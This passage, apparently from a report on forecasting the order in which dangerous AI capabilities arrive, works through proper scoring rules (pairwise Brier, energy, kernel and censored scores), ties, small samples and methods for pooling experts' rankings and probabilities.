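Both scores have weaknesses. The energy score is strictly proper, but Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, review tests in which it was more sensitive to errors in the average than to errors in the links between quantities, and distinguished less well between forecasts as the number of quantities grew. With few outcomes to score, it might not reveal that a forecaster had the links wrong.

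The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. An error that shifts every date equally does not affect the score, but this matters little if the question is about order. A more serious problem is that the score ignores the direction of the gap. If biology had arrived in 2028 and cyber in 2029, the forecaster in the first row would still have scored a perfect 0, despite being certain that cyber would come first. The variogram score is therefore suitable for grading forecasts of the time between two arrivals, but a second score is necessary to grade the order.

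Pic and colleagues explain how to build other scores in the same way. A scorer can transform both the forecast and the outcome, apply a proper score to the result, and add up several such scores. The total is still proper. The variogram score transforms each pair of dates into the gap between them. Transforming each pair into a yes-or-no answer about which came first gives the pairwise Brier score instead.

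### An energy score for orders

The energy score measures how far apart two lists of dates are. To grade orders, a scorer could replace that distance with the Kendall distance D:

E[D(X, y)] − ½ E[D(X, X′)]

Now y is the actual order, and X and X′ are orders drawn independently from the forecast. The resulting score equals the pairwise Brier total.

To see why, take one pair and let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to the sequence that occurred. An order drawn from the forecast disagrees with the outcome on this pair with probability 1 − p. Two orders drawn from the forecast disagree with each other if one has the pair right and the other has it wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The pair therefore contributes

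(1 − p) − ½ × 2p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²

which is its Brier score. For the invented forecast, the expected distance from the outcome is 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.95. Half the expected distance between two draws is 0.2475 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.5675. The difference is 0.3825, the same total as before.

The energy-type score for orders is therefore proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the pairwise probabilities. An earlier example, with the capabilities renamed A, B and C, proves this. One forecaster splits the probability equally between the order ABC and its reverse, CBA, and another gives all six orders equal odds. When ABC occurs, both score 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 on the pairs. The log score separates them, giving 0.693 for the first forecaster and 1.792 for the second.

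The first forecaster is certain that B will be second. Planners who believed this could postpone the defence against B until another capability had arrived. But the forecaster could report equal odds without losing anything on the pairwise score, and the planners would then never learn what the forecaster believed about B.

Mania, Ramdas and colleagues (2016) prove in *On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings* that a comparison based on the Kendall distance detects a difference between two sets of probabilities only if their pairwise probabilities differ. This limitation grows quickly with the number of capabilities. Three capabilities have six possible orders, whose probabilities can vary in five independent ways, and the pairwise probabilities capture three of these. With five capabilities, they capture only 10 of 119.

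The place scores separate the two forecasters in the example, with totals of 1.00 and 1.33, because the first was right about B's place. But a forecaster who gives one third to each of the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B puts every capability in every place with probability one third. This forecast gets the same place scores as equal odds on all six orders. The pairwise score can distinguish them, because this forecast puts A before B with probability two thirds instead of one half.

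With three capabilities, adding the place scores to the pairwise score gives a strictly proper total, because the place and pair probabilities together determine the probability of every order. With four, the total is no longer strictly proper. A forecast over the 24 possible orders has 23 independent probabilities, and the place and pair probabilities provide at most 9 + 6 = 15 independent values.

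### A kernel score

A kernel score can close the gap for any number of capabilities. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two things are. The one needed here is

k(x, y) = exp(−λ D(x, y))

where λ is a positive number that the scorer chooses. It equals 1 for identical orders and falls with every reversed pair. Statisticians call it the Mallows kernel. *From Sorting Algorithms to Scalable Kernels* (2025), which describes an existing method that uses this kernel to search for good orderings, gives the example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3. These differ on two of their six pairs, so their similarity is exp(−2λ).

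Replacing the distance in the energy score with 1 − k gives

½ − E[k(X, y)] + ½ E[k(X, X′)]

which is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right. If λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, each reversed pair halves the similarity. In the example with A, B and C, the average similarity between the outcome and the half-and-half forecast is (1 + 1/8)/2 = 0.5625. Two draws from that forecast also have an average similarity of 0.5625, so the score is 0.219. Equal odds score 0.281. The kernel score thus separates the two forecasts that the pairwise score could not.

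If A, C, B had occurred instead, the half-and-half forecaster would have scored 0.406, worse than equal odds. The forecaster's log score would have been infinite, because it gave that order no chance. The original forecast of B, C and S gets a kernel score of 0.179, against 0.281 for equal odds, for a skill of 0.36.

The repair works because the similarity falls exponentially, rather than linearly, with the Kendall distance. The distance is a sum over pairs, so its average depends only on the probability of each pairwise ordering, while the exponential is a product with one factor for each pair, so its average also depends on which orderings tend to occur together. Mania and colleagues prove that the Mallows kernel can distinguish any two different probability distributions over orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that a kernel with this property gives a strictly proper score.

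These results are established, but applying them to AI capabilities is only a proposal. Mania and colleagues used the kernel to compare groups of people and found, for instance, that European men and women rank sources of science news differently.

The scorer must choose λ, which controls how much credit near misses get. When λ is very small, the score behaves almost like the pairwise total. At λ = 0.1, the half-and-half forecast beats equal odds by only 4 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at ln 2. When λ is very large, it wins by 40 per cent, but near misses get no credit because any two different orders count as completely dissimilar. The value ln 2 is a reasonable compromise for three capabilities. With five or more, most orders differ on many pairs, so a smaller value may be better.

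The kernel score is harder to explain than the others, and few readers would know how to interpret a score of 0.179. It also requires a probability for every order, although a forecaster who builds a simulation can estimate the averages by drawing orders from it.

### Weighting the pairs that matter most

Some comparisons matter more than others. Planners who have to choose between a cyber defence and a biological one care most about the order of C and B. They can give that pair more weight in the total:

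Σ w × (p − o)², summed over all pairs

where w is the weight of a pair and o is 1 if the named capability came first and 0 if it did not. Suppose B and C have a weight of 4 and the other two pairs have a weight of 1. The invented forecast then scores

4 × 0.3025 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.29

and equal odds score 1.50. The forecaster's skill falls from 0.49 to 0.14, because the forecast was poor on the comparison that the planners needed.

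The weighted total is still proper if the scorer fixes the weights before anyone makes a forecast and none of them is negative, because multiplying a Brier score by a fixed positive number does not change which probability gives the best expected score. However, forecasters have no reason to think about a pair with zero weight, so every pair that readers might use should have a positive weight.

The kernel score can also be weighted, by counting some reversed pairs as more than one in the distance. The score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is above zero. *The Weighted Kendall and High-order Kernels for Permutations* (2018) develops kernels of this general kind for comparing rankings. Ekstrøm and colleagues weight places instead of pairs. In their version, a scorer can count only first place, which would suit planners who have time to prepare just one defence before the first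 capability arrives.

Weights that depend on the outcome distort forecasts. Suppose the scorer will give the pair B and C a weight of 4 if biology comes first, because that would be alarming, and a weight of 1 if cyber does. A forecaster who believes that biology comes first with probability q expects a score of

4q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

for stating p. This is lowest when

p = 4q / (4q + 1 − q)

If q is 0.45, the forecaster does best by stating 0.77, which predicts biology with some confidence even though they think cyber is slightly more likely to come first. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give the general form of this result and warn weather forecasters about it. For the same reason, they advise against scoring only the extreme events after seeing which ones occurred. Someone scoring AI forecasts would make that mistake by grading only the forecasts about whichever capability had just caused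 a disaster.

Choosing weights after the outcome is known also lets the scorer pick the winner. Suppose a rival forecaster had given B a 0.70 probability of coming before C, and B and C each a 0.60 probability of coming before S. The rival's unweighted total is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.41, slightly worse than the first forecaster's 0.3825. With a weight of 4 on the first pair, the rival scores 0.68 and easily beats the first forecaster's 1.29. Either set of weights is defensible, so a scorer who knew the outcome could justify either result.

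### Choosing a score

Two proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to depend on what the forecasts are for. Small samples add to the disagreement. In a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, the log score ranked the forecasters correctly after 1,000 forecasts, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) did not. The two scores agreed after a million forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores together.

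The pairwise Brier total seems the best main score. People can state pairwise probabilities without listing every order, near misses get credit, and readers can look up the pair that concerns them. When there are only three or four capabilities, scorers should also ask for the full set of probabilities and report the log score, which picks up differences that the pairwise probabilities leave out. The kernel score is a good alternative if some forecasters insist on probabilities of zero. The discrimination score is best for explaining results to the public, or for grading people who gave only dates or a ranking.

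| Score | What it rewards | What it misses | What forecasters must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Brier total | Accurate probabilities for each pair | How the pairs fit together | One probability for each pair |
| Log score | A high probability for the actual order | Near misses | A probability for every order, none of them zero |
| Discrimination score | Putting pairs in the right sequence | Calibration and the size of date errors | A ranking or a set of dates |
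| Energy score for dates | Accurate dates that move together correctly | In practice, many errors in the links between dates | Joint probabilities for all the dates |
| Variogram score | Accurate gaps between dates | Which capability comes first, and errors that shift every date equally | Joint probabilities for all the dates |
| Energy score with Kendall distance | The same as the pairwise Brier total | The same as the pairwise Brier total | One probability for each pair |
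| Kernel score | Accurate probabilities for whole orders, with credit for near misses | The length of the gaps between arrivals | A probability for every order, or a simulation that produces orders |

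## Scoring with ties, missing arrivals and very few cases

The scores described so far work best when every capability arrives, no two arrive on the same date, and there are many sequences to average over. Forecasts of AI capabilities may meet none of these conditions. Some capabilities will not have arrived when people want to score the forecast, one new model may cross two thresholds at once, and there will be only one sequence to score.

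### Capabilities that have not arrived

Statisticians call an arrival date censored if they know only that the event had not happened by the date of scoring. The term comes from survival analysis, which has roots in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends.

When only one of two capabilities has arrived, their order is already settled, because the other can only come later or never. Self-improvement therefore already counts as third at the High level, even though it has not arrived. At the Critical level, the arrival of cybersecurity settles its order relative to biology and self-improvement, but not the order of those two.

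Grading only the settled pairs favours forecasters who expected quick arrivals. Suppose a forecaster thinks that fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, at least one of cyber and biology will arrive before the scoring date, and cyber will come first with probability 0.90. If progress is slow, neither will arrive by then, and cyber will eventually come first with probability 0.20. The overall probability that cyber comes first is therefore 0.55. But the scorer will grade the pair only if progress is fast, and in that case the forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for stating 0.55 and 0.09 for stating 0.90. A rival who never considered slow progress would state 0.90 and probably score better.

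Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, show that if a scorer drops the cases that are still open, the best-scoring forecast for any case whose follow-up ends before the deadline is that the event will have happened. They encountered this problem in data on when customers cancel a music-streaming service. One method discarded customers whose outcome was still unknown, which biased it towards predicting cancellations, yet at long horizons it scored better than a method that handled those customers properly.

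Their remedy is to grade each question only after its deadline. The question "Will this capability arrive by the end of 2028?" would stay ungraded until then, even if the capability arrived in 2027.

The Metaculus forecasts for OpenAI's thresholds need similar caution. All three arrivals came earlier than forecast, but the forecast date for Critical in cybersecurity was April 2027, so any arrival recorded by the end of 2026 had to be early. Any capability that arrives much later than forecast is still missing from the record.

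### Scoring before the sequence is complete

One solution is to ask whether cyber will come first, biology will come first, or neither will arrive by the end of 2028. This question always has an answer by the deadline, and the scorer can use the multi-category Brier score or the log score. The deadline must be fixed in advance, but the scorer doesn't have to assume anything about later events.

The drawback is that the question mixes order with pace, though the log score can separate them. Suppose a forecaster gives cyber 0.45, biology 0.15 and neither 0.40, and cyber comes first. The log score is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Of this, 0.51 comes from giving only a 0.60 probability to at least one capability arriving in time. The other 0.29 comes from giving cyber a 0.75 probability (0.45/0.60) of coming first if at least one arrived in time.

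A scorer can grade that second part alone, as long as forecasters know from the start that they are predicting the order given that something arrives by the deadline. In the earlier example, the honest answer to that question would have been 0.90, but planners would have learned nothing from it about the order under slow progress.

For dates, the scorer can cut off the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, treat the forecast in the same way as the outcome, by collapsing everything after the cut-off into a single result, "not yet". The score then adds up squared errors only as far as the cut-off, c:

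∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt, from the start of the forecast to c

Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and the capability has not arrived by the start of 2029. The forecaster's score at that point is 0.17 years, or two months. A forecaster who was certain the capability would arrive at the start of 2028 scores a full year. The score is proper, but it ignores the probabilities given to later dates. A forecaster who gave the same probabilities for 2027 and 2028 but put the rest in the 2090s would also score two months.

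Meteorologists have begun to use similar methods. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, forecast the first day each autumn with an average temperature below freezing at 103 places in and around Norway. In some places and years, no such day came before the end of December. They scored the forecasts by adding up daily Brier scores up to day 120, which amounts to a CRPS with a cut-off. They knew of only one earlier use of survival methods in meteorology, from 2023. *Calibrated Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts of Arctic Sea Ice Advance and Retreat Dates* (2019) describes forecasts that also allow for the ice not retreating or returning within the season.

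A cut-off chosen in advance cannot depend on when the capability arrives. If observation can end at unpredictable times, Jonkers and colleagues have to assume that those times are unrelated to the arrival date, given the known factors. That assumption could fail if a developer withdraws a threshold because its models are getting close to it, since the missing arrivals would then be the ones most likely to have come soon.

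Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that survival analysis has no broadly accepted measure that stays unbiased when the time of an event is linked to the time observation ends. In their simulations, the usual measures became more biased as this link grew stronger, and scores could improve while the predictions got worse.

The most popular measure in survival analysis is the concordance index, which is the discrimination score from the previous section with the unsettled pairs left out. If m of k capabilities have arrived by a single scoring date, the number of settled pairs is

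m(m − 1)/2 + m(k − m)

For OpenAI's six thresholds, of which three have arrived, this gives 3 + 9 = 12, the number used to score the Metaculus dates.

The index represents all pairs only if the settled pairs resemble the rest, and often they do not. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* points out that a pair of low-risk patients is likely to stay unsettled, because neither has the event during the study. The same is likely for a pair of remote AI capabilities. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of pair that tend to go missing, but that does not help when all capabilities share one scoring date, because a pair in which both capabilities arrive after that date can never be counted and so cannot be given more weight.

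The bias also may not cancel out when a scorer compares two forecasters, because its size depends on how each model orders the cases (*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, 2026). The concordance index is also not a proper score. The three-way question is therefore better for grading order, and the index is best kept for forecasters who gave only dates.

### When two capabilities arrive together

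A tie is most likely when a developer announces several decisions in one system card. The simplest method is to count a tie as half a win for each capability. In the Brier score (p − o)², o is then 1 if cyber comes first, 0 if biology does and ½ if they tie.

This changes what forecasters should say. A squared error is lowest on average when the forecaster states the mean of the possible outcomes, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If a is the probability that cyber comes first and t is the probability of a tie, the mean is

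a × 1 + t × ½ = a + t/2

The best number to state is therefore the probability that cyber comes first plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose one forecaster gives cyber first a probability of 0.30, a tie 0.50 and biology first 0.20, while another gives them 0.55, 0 and 0.45. Both should state 0.55, even though the first forecaster sees a 0.50 chance that planners will need both defences at once.

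Asking about ties separately reveals the difference. A tie lies between one capability arriving first and the other arriving first, like a draw in football, so the ranked probability score (RPS) is suitable.

| Outcome | Tie counted as half, both forecasters | RPS, first forecaster | RPS, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber first | 0.2025 | 0.53 | 0.405 |
| Tie | 0.0025 | 0.13 | 0.505 |
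| Biology first | 0.3025 | 0.73 | 0.605 |

If the two capabilities tie, the half-point method gives both forecasters an almost perfect score, including the one who ruled a tie out.

Mason and Weigel leave tied outcomes out of the discrimination score because nobody can pick the wetter of two equally wet days. This makes little difference with thousands of pairs of days, but with AI it would discard some of the very few cases available, including those that gave planners the least time to prepare.

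Forecasters also need to know how close two arrivals must be to count as a tie. A 30-day window can produce contradictions. If three capabilities arrive on 1 January, 25 January and 18 February, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first comes before the third. This is harmless if the scorer grades each pair separately. For a full order, it is simpler to count arrivals as tied only if they are announced on the same day. Allowing ties raises the number of possible orders from 6 to 13 for three capabilities, and from 120 to 541 for five, which is another reason to ask about pairs. A complete question about a pair has four possible answers: the first capability, the second, both together, or neither by the deadline.

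### How little one sequence can show

A random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of ordering three capabilities correctly, a 1 in 24 chance with four and a 1 in 120 chance with five. Ordering three correctly is therefore weak evidence of skill, and so is ordering five correctly if many people tried. If 100 people guess at random, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of them orders all five correctly.

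Partial successes are also easy to overrate. For n capabilities ranked at random, Kendall's tau averages zero and has a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

which is about 0.355 for six. A forecaster who gets 11 of the 15 pairs right has a tau of 0.47, but a random order does at least as well 14 per cent of the time. The forecaster would need 13 correct pairs to bring that figure below 5 per cent.

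The results of some of the 15 pairs determine the results of others, so the pairs are not 15 separate tests. If they were independent coin tosses, tau would have a standard deviation of 0.258. Its actual standard deviation is 0.355, about what eight independent tosses would produce.

Probability forecasts have the same problem. The invented forecaster of OpenAI's High levels gave the actual order a probability of 0.30, 1.8 times what it would have if every order were equally likely. A reader who initially favoured neither the forecaster's probabilities nor equal ones should now think there is a 64 per cent chance that the forecaster's are better. If the forecaster's probabilities were exactly right, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in their favour would take about ten independent sequences on average.

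### Finding more cases

Scorers could look for more sequences in several places, but none of them supplies fully independent cases.

- Several developers could each provide a sequence. They use similar methods and hardware, however, so one technical advance may move the same capability forward at all of them. Their thresholds also differ.
- Each level of a framework could provide one. OpenAI's announcements followed different orders at High and Critical, so a second level does add information, but a surprise in biology at one level makes a surprise at the next more likely.
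- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, could provide a sequence separate from that of closed ones. If they mostly copy the methods of closed models, they may repeat the same order some months later.
- Benchmark milestones are the most plentiful source. A scorer could ask which of two tests a model will pass first and learn the answer within months. But skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to dangerous capabilities.

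Asking the same people for a new forecast every month does not add sequences either, because all their forecasts concern the same outcome.

A standard formula shows how much dependence matters. If the scores for n cases all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. Three developers with two levels each give six sequences. If r is 0.6, an invented figure, they are worth 1.5 independent ones. Sixty sequences would be worth only 1.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/r, or 1.7. If r is 0.1, sixty would be worth 8.7. It is therefore better to look for a few cases that differ from one another than for many similar ones.

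*Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can hide variations in performance and make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Suppose a forecaster gets 95 of 100 obvious pairs right and 5 of 10 difficult ones. The pooled result is 91 per cent, although the forecaster did no better than chance on the difficult pairs, where planners needed help. Scorers should report the two groups separately.

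### How meteorologists handle dependent cases

Weather forecasts are also dependent, since a forecast that is wrong today is often wrong tomorrow for the same reason. Meteorologists often estimate the uncertainty in a score with the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from their record, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new record of the same length. They recalculate the score, repeat this many times and measure how much the scores vary.

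The ordinary bootstrap treats every day as independent. Gilleland warns in *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference* that this is not appropriate for comparing two weather models. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days instead, which preserves the links between neighbouring days. In an example from UCAR (2009), a US organisation for atmospheric research, a statistic had a mean of −0.17. The ordinary bootstrap gave a 95 per cent interval of −0.27 to −0.06, and the block bootstrap gave −0.47 to 0.11. The wider interval includes zero, so the statistic can no longer be clearly distinguished from zero.

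Block resampling works only if there are enough blocks. For AI capabilities, each developer could be a block, but three developers allow only ten different resampled records, and the developers are linked. If all AI progress counts as one block, every resampled record is identical and the interval has no width. That would look like perfect precision, but a single block provides no variation from which to estimate uncertainty.

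With so few cases, scorers should publish every forecast and outcome alongside the average. They can also leave out each developer or capability in turn and recalculate the result, to see whether one case decides the ranking of forecasters. Mason and Weigel recommend giving the public a range of scores instead of a significance test, because non-experts could easily confuse the test's probability with the score. For AI, any such range would depend on an assumed correlation between cases, which the scorer should state.

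### Forecasts that change what happens

A warning about AI may reduce harm without changing when a capability arrives. For example, if a forecast that dangerous biological capabilities will arrive first leads governments to screen orders of synthetic DNA, the screening may prevent an attack, but a model could still cross the capability threshold on the same date. A scorer who graded the forecast by the harm would penalise the forecaster for a successful warning. To avoid this, the rule for deciding when a capability has arrived should count unreleased models and tests with safeguards switched off.

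Other responses change the arrival itself or when people notice it. A developer might remove papers on dangerous viruses from its model's training data, which could delay the capability. It might instead test the model's biology skills more often and detect sooner that it has crossed the threshold. Lerch and colleagues mention a similar problem in marketing, where a forecast can influence which products a company develops or advertises.

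Even a proper score can reward exaggeration in such cases. Suppose developers respond to a forecast by testing cyber more thoroughly, so that a stated probability of p makes the true probability that they announce cyber first

0.4 + 0.5p

The usual proof that honesty gives the best expected score assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. When it does have an effect, an inaccurate forecast can score better. For example, if stating 0.80 makes the true probability 0.80, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims certainty and this raises the true probability only to 0.90, the claim is wrong, but the expected score improves to 0.10.

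Forecasters could seal their forecasts until the scoring date, but then planners couldn't use them. They could also make two forecasts, one assuming developers carry on as usual and one assuming they remove the dangerous material, but only the one whose condition came true could be scored. A third option is to publish a group's combined forecast and keep the individual ones sealed. The combined forecast might still change what developers do, but each member would have little influence on it and so little to gain from exaggerating.

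## Combining experts' forecasts of an order

A panel of experts collectively knows more than any one member, but their forecasts of an order are easy to combine badly. Some common methods give an uncertain forecast of which capability will come first even when all the experts agree. Others produce majorities that contradict each other.

### What to ask

Organisers can ask experts for a ranking, for pairwise probabilities, for dates, or for joint scenarios that cover all the capabilities at once.

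| Question | Main advantage | How the answers can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Quick to give | It may put a capability ahead of its own prerequisite |
| Pairwise probabilities | Show how confident the expert is | Three pairs may contradict one another |
| A probability for each date | Show the gaps between arrivals | Arrival by 2028 may get a higher probability than arrival by 2030, and the links between dates are missing |
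| Joint scenarios | Show how the dates move together | The probabilities may not add up to 1, or a detailed scenario may get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it |

People often find it easier to rank things than to put numbers on them. *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) gives the example of American cities, which people can order by population more reliably than they can estimate the populations. But an expert who is 51 per cent sure of an order gives the same ranking as one who is 99 per cent sure.

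The best main question is probably one that asks experts for joint scenarios. Each expert could write down ten futures that seem equally likely and, in each one, give every capability either a date or "not by the deadline". If cyber comes before biology in six of the ten, the expert's pairwise probability is 0.60. All of an expert's probabilities come from the same ten futures, so they cannot contradict one another. However, ten futures are too few to express a 3 per cent chance.

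Organisers should also ask experts directly for a few pairwise probabilities. If an expert states 0.80 for a pair but their futures imply 0.60, they have to decide which figure to keep.

### Why averaging dates separately fails

Suppose one expert expects capability A in 2027 and capability B in 2028, while another expects A in 2031 and B in 2032. They disagree about the pace of progress, but both are certain that A will come first.

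An organiser who pools the dates separately gives A an even chance of arriving in 2027 or 2031, and B an even chance of arriving in 2028 or 2032. If the organiser then treats the two dates as independent, the four combinations are equally likely. B comes first in only one, with A in 2031 and B in 2028, so the probability that A comes first falls to 0.75.

More experts make the problem worse. Suppose there are n experts, each four years later than the last, and all of them expect B one year after A. A date for A from one expert comes before a date for B from another only if the second expert is at least as late as the first. The pooled probability that A comes first is therefore

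(n + 1) / (2n)

which is 0.75 for two experts and 0.55 for ten. A large panel that agreed completely about the order would appear to have almost no opinion about it.

The solution is to pool whole forecasts. The organiser gives each expert's pair of dates a probability of one half. A comes first in both pairs, so the combined probability that A comes first is 1.

### How meteorologists restore the links

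Weather forecasters meet the same problem when they correct their forecasts. They run a model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The ensemble usually has systematic errors, so they correct the forecast for each place and each quantity separately. This can destroy the links between these forecasts. Checking each forecast separately would not reveal the damage. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen show this with simulated forecasts that are right at every point in time but wrong about how the points are related.

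Ensemble copula coupling restores the links by reusing the rank order of the original forecasts. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013) describe the method in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*. Applied to the two experts, it would work like this:

1. Collect the original forecasts, which are 2027 and 2028 from the first expert, and 2031 and 2032 from the second.
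2. Correct the dates for each capability separately. Suppose people who expect slow progress have usually been too pessimistic, and the corrected dates are 2027 and 2029 for A, and 2028 and 2030 for B.
3. Rank the original dates within each capability. The first expert gave the earlier date for both A and B.
4. Hand out the corrected dates in the same ranks. The first expert gets 2027 and 2028, and the second gets 2029 and 2030.

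A again comes first in both pairs. An organiser who skipped steps 3 and 4 and treated the corrected dates as independent would still have got 0.75.

The method restores which dates belong together, but it may not restore the order. If the correction had moved B's dates to 2026 and 2028, for example, B would have come first in both pairs. That would be reasonable if the organiser had good evidence that experts' dates for B are too late.

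The Schaake shuffle takes the ranks from past observations instead. For AI, these might be the dates on which two developers reached lower levels of A and B. If one developer was earlier on both, the shuffle pairs the corrected dates as before. If one developer was earlier on A and the other on B, it pairs 2027 with 2030 and 2029 with 2028, even if every expert linked an early A with an early B. The probability that A comes first then drops to 0.50.

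Two past cases therefore have a lot of influence. Meteorologists have far more cases to draw on, but no comparable archive exists for AI capabilities. The original version of the shuffle used observations from other years within a week of the same calendar date, according to *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (Schefzik, 2015). Schefzik's own version chooses past days on which the forecasts resembled the current one.

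Ensemble copula coupling needs no archive, but it assumes that the ensemble represents the links correctly and that its members are statistically indistinguishable. Runs of one weather model may satisfy the second assumption, but forecasts from a virologist and a security researcher do not.

Reordering helps only when the forecast errors are related to one another. Schefzik and colleagues tested their method on forecasts for Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg. For air pressure, correcting each city's forecast separately barely improved the energy score, from 1.478 to 1.473, and reordering then lowered it to 1.428. For temperature, reordering made almost no difference (1.929 to 1.927), because temperature errors at cities that far apart were nearly unrelated. Comparisons of the two methods have often found similar performance, according to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble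 post-processing* (2022). Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, says that studies have found no method of this kind that is best everywhere.

An AI panel can usually avoid the problem by keeping each expert's dates together, which leaves nothing to restore. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) points out that coupling leaves the original ensemble unchanged, because it already has the right ranks. Organisers can still correct an expert's pace by multiplying all of that expert's waiting times by the same factor, which never changes the order.

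### Combining rankings

Some experts will give only a ranking. Suppose five experts rank biology (B), cybersecurity (C) and AI self-improvement (S). Three of them say B, C, S and two say C, S, B.

The Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. C gets 12 points, B gets 11 and S gets 7, so the combined order is C, B, S. Kemeny's method chooses the order with the smallest total Kendall distance from the experts' rankings, meaning the fewest reversed pairs. The order B, C, S has a total distance of 4 and C, B, S has 5, so Kemeny's order is B, C, S.

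The methods give different orders because the two dissenters put B last, which lowers its Borda score. If the organiser removed S from the list, B would beat C by 8 points to 7. A third capability that nobody expects to come first can thus change the Borda order of biology and cyber. Kemeny's order is better for planners who care about particular pairs, although it takes much more computation for long lists.

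Neither method can rescue a panel whose majorities form a cycle. Suppose three experts give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Pair | Experts who agree | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | ABC and CAB | 2 to 1 |
| B before C | ABC and BCA | 2 to 1 |
| C before A | BCA and CAB | 2 to 1 |

Each expert's order is consistent, but the majority judgments form a cycle, so no order can satisfy all of them. The Borda count gives all three capabilities 6 points. Kemeny's method gives a three-way tie between the experts' own orders, each with a total distance of 4. If the panel voted on one pair at a time, the chair could choose the winner by choosing which pair came first. Starting with A and B would make C the winner, because A beats B but loses to C, while starting with B and C would make A the winner.

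The contradiction disappears if the panel reports probabilities instead of a single ranking. When each of the three orders has a probability of one third, each of the three statements in the table has a probability of two thirds.

Statisticians also fit models to sets of rankings. The Mallows model assumes that experts' answers scatter around a central order, and that an answer with d reversed pairs has a probability proportional to

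exp(−θd)

where a larger θ means closer agreement. If θ is ln 2 and there are three capabilities, an expert gives the central order with probability 0.38 and its exact reverse with probability 0.05. The central order that fits the answers best is Kemeny's order.

The Plackett-Luce model gives each capability a strength. The probability that a capability comes first is its share of the total strength, and the same rule then applies to those that remain. With strengths of 5 for C, 3 for B and 2 for S, the order C, B, S has a probability of 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.30. The model needs only one number per capability, but it cannot represent every belief. For example, it would turn the earlier forecast split between ABC and its reverse into equal odds on all six orders.

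Both models describe how experts' answers vary. They give the probability that capabilities will appear in a particular order only if the experts' disagreement matches the true uncertainty. Ten experts who all make the same mistake would produce a very high θ.

### Experiments on pooled rankings

Psychologists have tested whether combined rankings are more accurate than individual ones. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues gave 78 students 17 tasks, each with ten items to put in order, such as US presidents by when they served or books by release date. An ordering of ten items can have at most 45 pairs in the wrong order, and guessing gives 22.5 on average.

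| Ranking | Average number of reversed pairs |
|---|---|
| Average student | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 9.67 |
| Best single student across all tasks | 7.8 |
| Borda count | 7.47 |
| Mallows model | 7.29 |
| Thurstonian model | 7.29 |

The Thurstonian model places the items along a line and assumes that each person perceives the items' positions with some error. Both this model and the Mallows model allowed for students who were purely guessing, but they did only slightly better than the Borda count. The most common answer did badly because few students gave the same order, and in eight of the tasks no two students did.

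The combined rankings had roughly half the errors of the average student's ranking, but they were rarely perfect. The Borda count and the two models did not produce a perfect order for any task.

These tasks tested memory, but people forecasting AI have to predict. Lee and colleagues added four prediction tasks covering American football, basketball and a reality television show. Most individuals did little better than chance. The combined ranking from a Thurstonian model was always among the best, and for football it beat every participant. It also beat the Borda count in all four tasks, though the researchers consider the evidence that it is better far from definitive.

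The model gave more weight to people whose answers were close to the group's. It estimated how knowledgeable each person was without using the correct order, and these estimates had a correlation with people's actual accuracy of about 0.85 in three of the four prediction tasks and 0.48 in the fourth.

This is a risky way to weight AI experts. It works when well-informed people agree because they know the truth and others make unrelated mistakes. AI experts read many of the same papers and may share the same mistakes. For example, most of the biologists and superforecasters described earlier predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists years later than it did. A model of this kind would have rated anyone who gave the right answer as one of the least informed members of the panel.

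### Averaging probabilities

For experts who give probabilities, the simplest method is to average them. The average's Brier score is never worse than the experts' average score. If pᵢ is each expert's probability, p̄ is their average and o is the outcome, then

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

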